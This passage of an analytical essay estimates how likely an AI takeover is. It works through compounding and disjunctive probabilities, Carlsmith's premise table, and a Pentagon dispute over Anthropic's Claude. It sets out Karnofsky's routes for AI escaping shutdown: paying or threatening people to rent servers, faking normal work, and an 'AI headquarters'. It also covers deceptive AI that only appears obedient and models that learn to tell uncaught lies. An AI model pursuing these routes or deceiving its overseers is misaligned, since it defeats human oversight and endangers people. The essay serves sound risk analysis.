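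The government was guarding against an AI that refuses orders, but a misaligned AI that was waiting for its chance would follow them. If governments reward the suppliers whose models object least, they may end up with an AI that seems perfectly obedient, as a deceptive one would. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas calls Claude "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calls it "a fundamental black box". The same concern would apply to any other company's model.

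Anthropic argued that it can't control its models once the military has deployed them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, the company couldn't switch off an army's AI in the middle of a battle. It also couldn't stop a misaligned copy there, so the army would have to notice the problem itself. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers faces the same trade-off. It needn't fear that the supplier will withdraw the model, but it is still exposed to any goal that training left in the weights.

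The ban was also narrower in practice than it sounded. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. It also would not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Any flaw that a misaligned model hid in such software would remain after the contractor stopped using the model.

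The United States tried to dismiss one AI while treating AI in general as something it could not fight without. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it said that judges should not manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reports. Having several suppliers makes it possible to dismiss one of them, but it would help much less if their models shared a fault or had begun to cooperate, because the army would then have to manage without any of them. Armies and ministries could test whether they can still manage without AI by switching it all off for a few days and trying to work as usual.

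## How likely it is that all the steps succeed

People who agree about every obstacle to an AI takeover can still disagree widely about whether it could succeed. Steckler admits that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, which makes each one easy to dismiss. But an AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and find people careless enough to let it happen. Steckler thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of all the necessary events makes the worst scenarios improbable.

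If two unrelated events each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that both happen is 25%, and each further event that must happen lowers it again. People are bad at allowing for this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. They asked another group how likely the two countries were to break off relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could come about. For the same reason, a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* may seem more likely than it is.

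Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is estimated as if the earlier steps had already succeeded. For example, the chance that an AI could hold on to power has to be the chance for an unusually capable AI, one that has already outwitted its developers and beaten its rivals.

### Obstacles that fall together

Suppose an AI has to get past six obstacles and has a 50% chance at each. If the obstacles are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, the AI passes all six with probability 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

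Suppose nobody knows how capable the AI will be. There is a 20% chance that it is so capable that it passes each of the six obstacles with probability 0.9. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.4. The average chance at each obstacle is 50%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or about 11%, which is seven times the 1.6% chance it would have if each obstacle were an independent 50% chance. An AI that has passed several obstacles is probably the very capable kind, so its chance of passing the next one rises. That chance is 50% at the first obstacle, then 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87% at the others, if it has passed all the earlier ones.

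Almost all of the 11% comes from the stronger AI. Lowering the weaker AI's chance at each obstacle from 40% to 30% would leave the total at about 11%, but lowering the stronger AI's chance from 90% to 70% would reduce the total to below 3%. The total also depends on how likely the AI is to be the stronger kind. The total would be about 27% if the two kinds were equally likely, and 1.5% if the probability of the stronger kind were only 2%.

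So believers and sceptics disagree mainly about how capable AI could become, and about how often even the most capable AI would fail. Much of Steckler's evidence concerns obstacles that any hacker would face in today's armies. A believer could accept all of it and keep the 11%. To change the believer's mind, a sceptic needs to point to obstacles that even an extremely capable AI could do little to remove, such as the three months it takes to make a chip.

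Success at one obstacle can also make the next one harder. Steckler expects the physical work to take long enough for the world to become more alert to the danger. If the AI has a 50% chance at the first obstacle, and each success alerts its opponents enough to lower its next chance by five percentage points, it has about a 0.2% chance of passing all six. Whether the real figure is closer to 11% or 0.2% depends a lot on how much the AI can do unnoticed.

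### One route may be enough

Sotala's 2018 work describes catastrophic AI risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things going wrong would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 15%.

Both sides are partly right, because every step of a takeover must succeed, but most steps can be done in more than one way. Steckler's three ways of getting military power, for example, are seizing weapons, building them, and getting armies to stand down. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the AI would have a 49% chance of managing at least one. Engineers show such combinations in a fault tree, a diagram of which failures cause an accident on their own and which do so only together. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*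 (2016) applies this method to AI and treats gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps.

Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, lists several ways for AI systems to avoid being shut down, and blocking one would not block the others. They could persuade, pay or threaten people to rent property and servers for them. They could stay on a company's own computers and fake the signs of normal work, or offer a government their help in return for protection. They could also combine these, for example by faking normal work until they had recruited enough people. Karnofsky calls the resulting base an "AI headquarters". It would officially belong to people, so the authorities might overlook it.

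Adding up the chances of different routes can also mislead, because routes that look separate often share a step. Whether an AI gained power through money, hacking or drones, it would still have to survive without people's consent. If it had only a 5% chance of doing that, its total chance of success could not exceed 5%, however many routes it had.

A failed attempt may also prevent the AI from trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a 10% chance of exposing the AI and ending its bid for power, and an 85% chance of doing neither. If there were no risk of exposure, the AI would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The risk of exposure lowers that to about 27%. Even with unlimited attempts, the AI would succeed only a third of the time, because exposure is twice as likely as success. Having many routes therefore helps most when the AI can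 abandon one without being exposed.

### Whether numbers could replace brilliance

The very capable AI in the six-obstacle example does not have to be a superintelligence. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training took 10^30 operations and one copy needed 10^14 operations a second, the computers used for training could afterwards run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky arrived at several hundred million copies, working from estimates by Cotra and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow into the billions.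 Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Newer forecasts are higher or assume more capable copies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimated one to ten billion copies for a single company by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, updated in 2025, reports that many people expect the leading projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than a person. A million minds working at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million at human speed.

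Most of those copies would be busy with their customers' work. A misaligned AI could use them for its own plans only as far as it could hide what they were doing. If it could divert one in a thousand of 300 million copies, it would have 300,000 workers, more than Google employs. That would be plenty for hacking or research, where many attempts can run at the same time, but it would not shorten an experiment or a sea voyage.

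Large numbers also don't bring power by themselves. In 1901 nearly 300 million Indians, about as many as Karnofsky's copies, lived under British rule, although fewer than 200,000 British people lived in India. The Indians had far more hands than the copies would, but they had no common plan and did not control the army. Britain left in 1947, after Indians had become much better organised over several decades. Copies with the same goals might organise much faster, but they would also need something like an army.

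In reply to the objection that rival companies' AI systems would hold one another back, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate against people, so what matters is the total number of AIs relative to the number of people. This assumption makes a human defeat more plausible but rule by a single AI less plausible, because AIs from different companies would still have to decide which of them was in charge.

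### How far the comparison with chess goes

Some people who believe an AI could take control think it is a mistake to list obstacles at all, because, they argue, a much more capable agent will find a route that nobody listed. A beginner who plays a chess master can't name the moves that will decide the game, but can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky has compared humanity's position against a superintelligence to that of a ten-year-old playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

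The chess comparison is a good reply to anyone who feels safe because they can't imagine how an AI would take control. OpenAI's developers hadn't imagined that their agents would turn an old German wiki into a message board. But a beginner expects to lose to a master because the master has already won thousands of games. No AI has ever conquered anything, so the comparison depends on the assumption that an AI would outmatch the world as badly as Stockfish outmatches a child.

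Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, makes a similar assumption in a more formal argument:

1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned.
4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.

Dung concludes that AI will disempower humanity, reasoning that an AI that is capable of doing so and tries will succeed. The argument has no separate step for whether the attempt succeeds, so "capable" has to rule out everything that could make the attempt fail. In ordinary speech, people can be capable of something and still fail. For example, professional footballers are all capable of scoring a penalty, but they miss about one in four.

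Chess leaves out most of what makes people fail. Both players see the whole board, no move depends on luck, and the pieces never break down. In April 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters to rescue hostages from Tehran. The plan needed at least six, but a dust storm and mechanical faults left only five in working order, and the commanders called off the mission. A better planner might have sent twelve, but twelve would have been harder to hide. Even the very capable AI in the example, which fails at only one obstacle in ten, fails at some point almost half the time.

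Machines have also mastered poker, which involves luck and hidden cards. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, but it lost many of those hands. An AI trying to gain control could improve its odds by waiting for a good opportunity, but if people caught it trying, they might not let it try again.

Starting positions also matter. A version of the chess program Leela can beat masters in fast games when it starts without its queen, though it does worse when they have longer to think. An AI with no army might also win if events moved too quickly for people to respond. Outnumbering a strong player doesn't always help either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. But the team could make only one move at a time, while states, companies and armies can all act at once and would have AI of their own.

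In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to picturing AI as a separate species. The chess comparison does something similar by putting humanity on one side and AI on the other. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that AI could be a dangerous opponent but warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable". An AI that could beat any individual might still lose to a large organisation with good tools.

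Skill at chess may also be a poor guide to skill at politics. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that AI may become excellent at narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, while remaining bad at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. Such an AI could carry out dangerous parts of a takeover that had no realistic chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to come before the danger from AI that acts only when it has a plausible chance of winning. If so, the world might see several serious attempts before any AI could succeed, and those attempts would be poor evidence of how likely success was.

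### What the published estimates measure

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the whole argument. It covers the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
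| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

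In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The original estimate had varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood, and using the lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%.

By late 2026, AI agents could plan, hack and persuade well enough that the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%.

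If we assume that an AI seeks power, the fifth premise is more relevant than the total, which is small mostly because of doubt about whether people will build and use such an AI. In the fifth premise, Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that AI systems go on to disempower nearly everyone once they are seeking power and have done $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith did not give a higher estimate because people would probably respond to disasters on that scale. They might recall products, pass laws or sign treaties. Nuclear accidents helped to slow the spread of nuclear power, and countries have mostly held back from cloning people. But global warming is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about warming in the 1980s. Developers might also fix only the symptoms. If they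 punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch, and the warning signs could stop while the AI is still dangerous.

Carlsmith's 40% covers the combined effect of all misaligned systems, including rivals that never unite, so it is not the chance that one AI would rule. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in how the world is run, even though, as Carlsmith points out, no single person or institution rules it. The estimate also assumes that AI systems have already done enormous damage, which an AI at the start of its bid for power has not. On Carlsmith's numbers, the chance that such an AI would end up as sole ruler should therefore be well below 40%.

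Carlsmith discusses three ways that multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give an argument with six premises more than about 53%, or one with twenty more than about 12%, however good the argument is. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

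For this last reason Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. The total also leaves out disempowerment without any power-seeking, which Kulveit and colleagues describe. But merging the premises into one or two would not remove the problem, because it would hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also mentions a bias in the other direction, from talking about AI mostly with people who worry about it.

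Newer estimates concern human rulers. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. The figure adds up the chances of several routes, using a simple model and a lot of guesswork. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company.

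These numbers can't be added to Carlsmith's or compared directly with them, because nonplus assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, while Carlsmith's catastrophe can happen only if they haven't. The two dangers have a lot in common, as Forethought pointed out about its work on coups. Forethought also suggested that the best way for a person to take over the world might be to seize the leading AI country first.

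The most useful figure for judging an AI's chances may be the total for routes that involve a company leader but no head of government, which is about 8%. It is low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A misaligned AI inside that company would face the same government. It would be weaker than the chief executive in one respect, because it would have no legal right to the company's money or computers, but officials watching the chief executive might not think to watch the AI.
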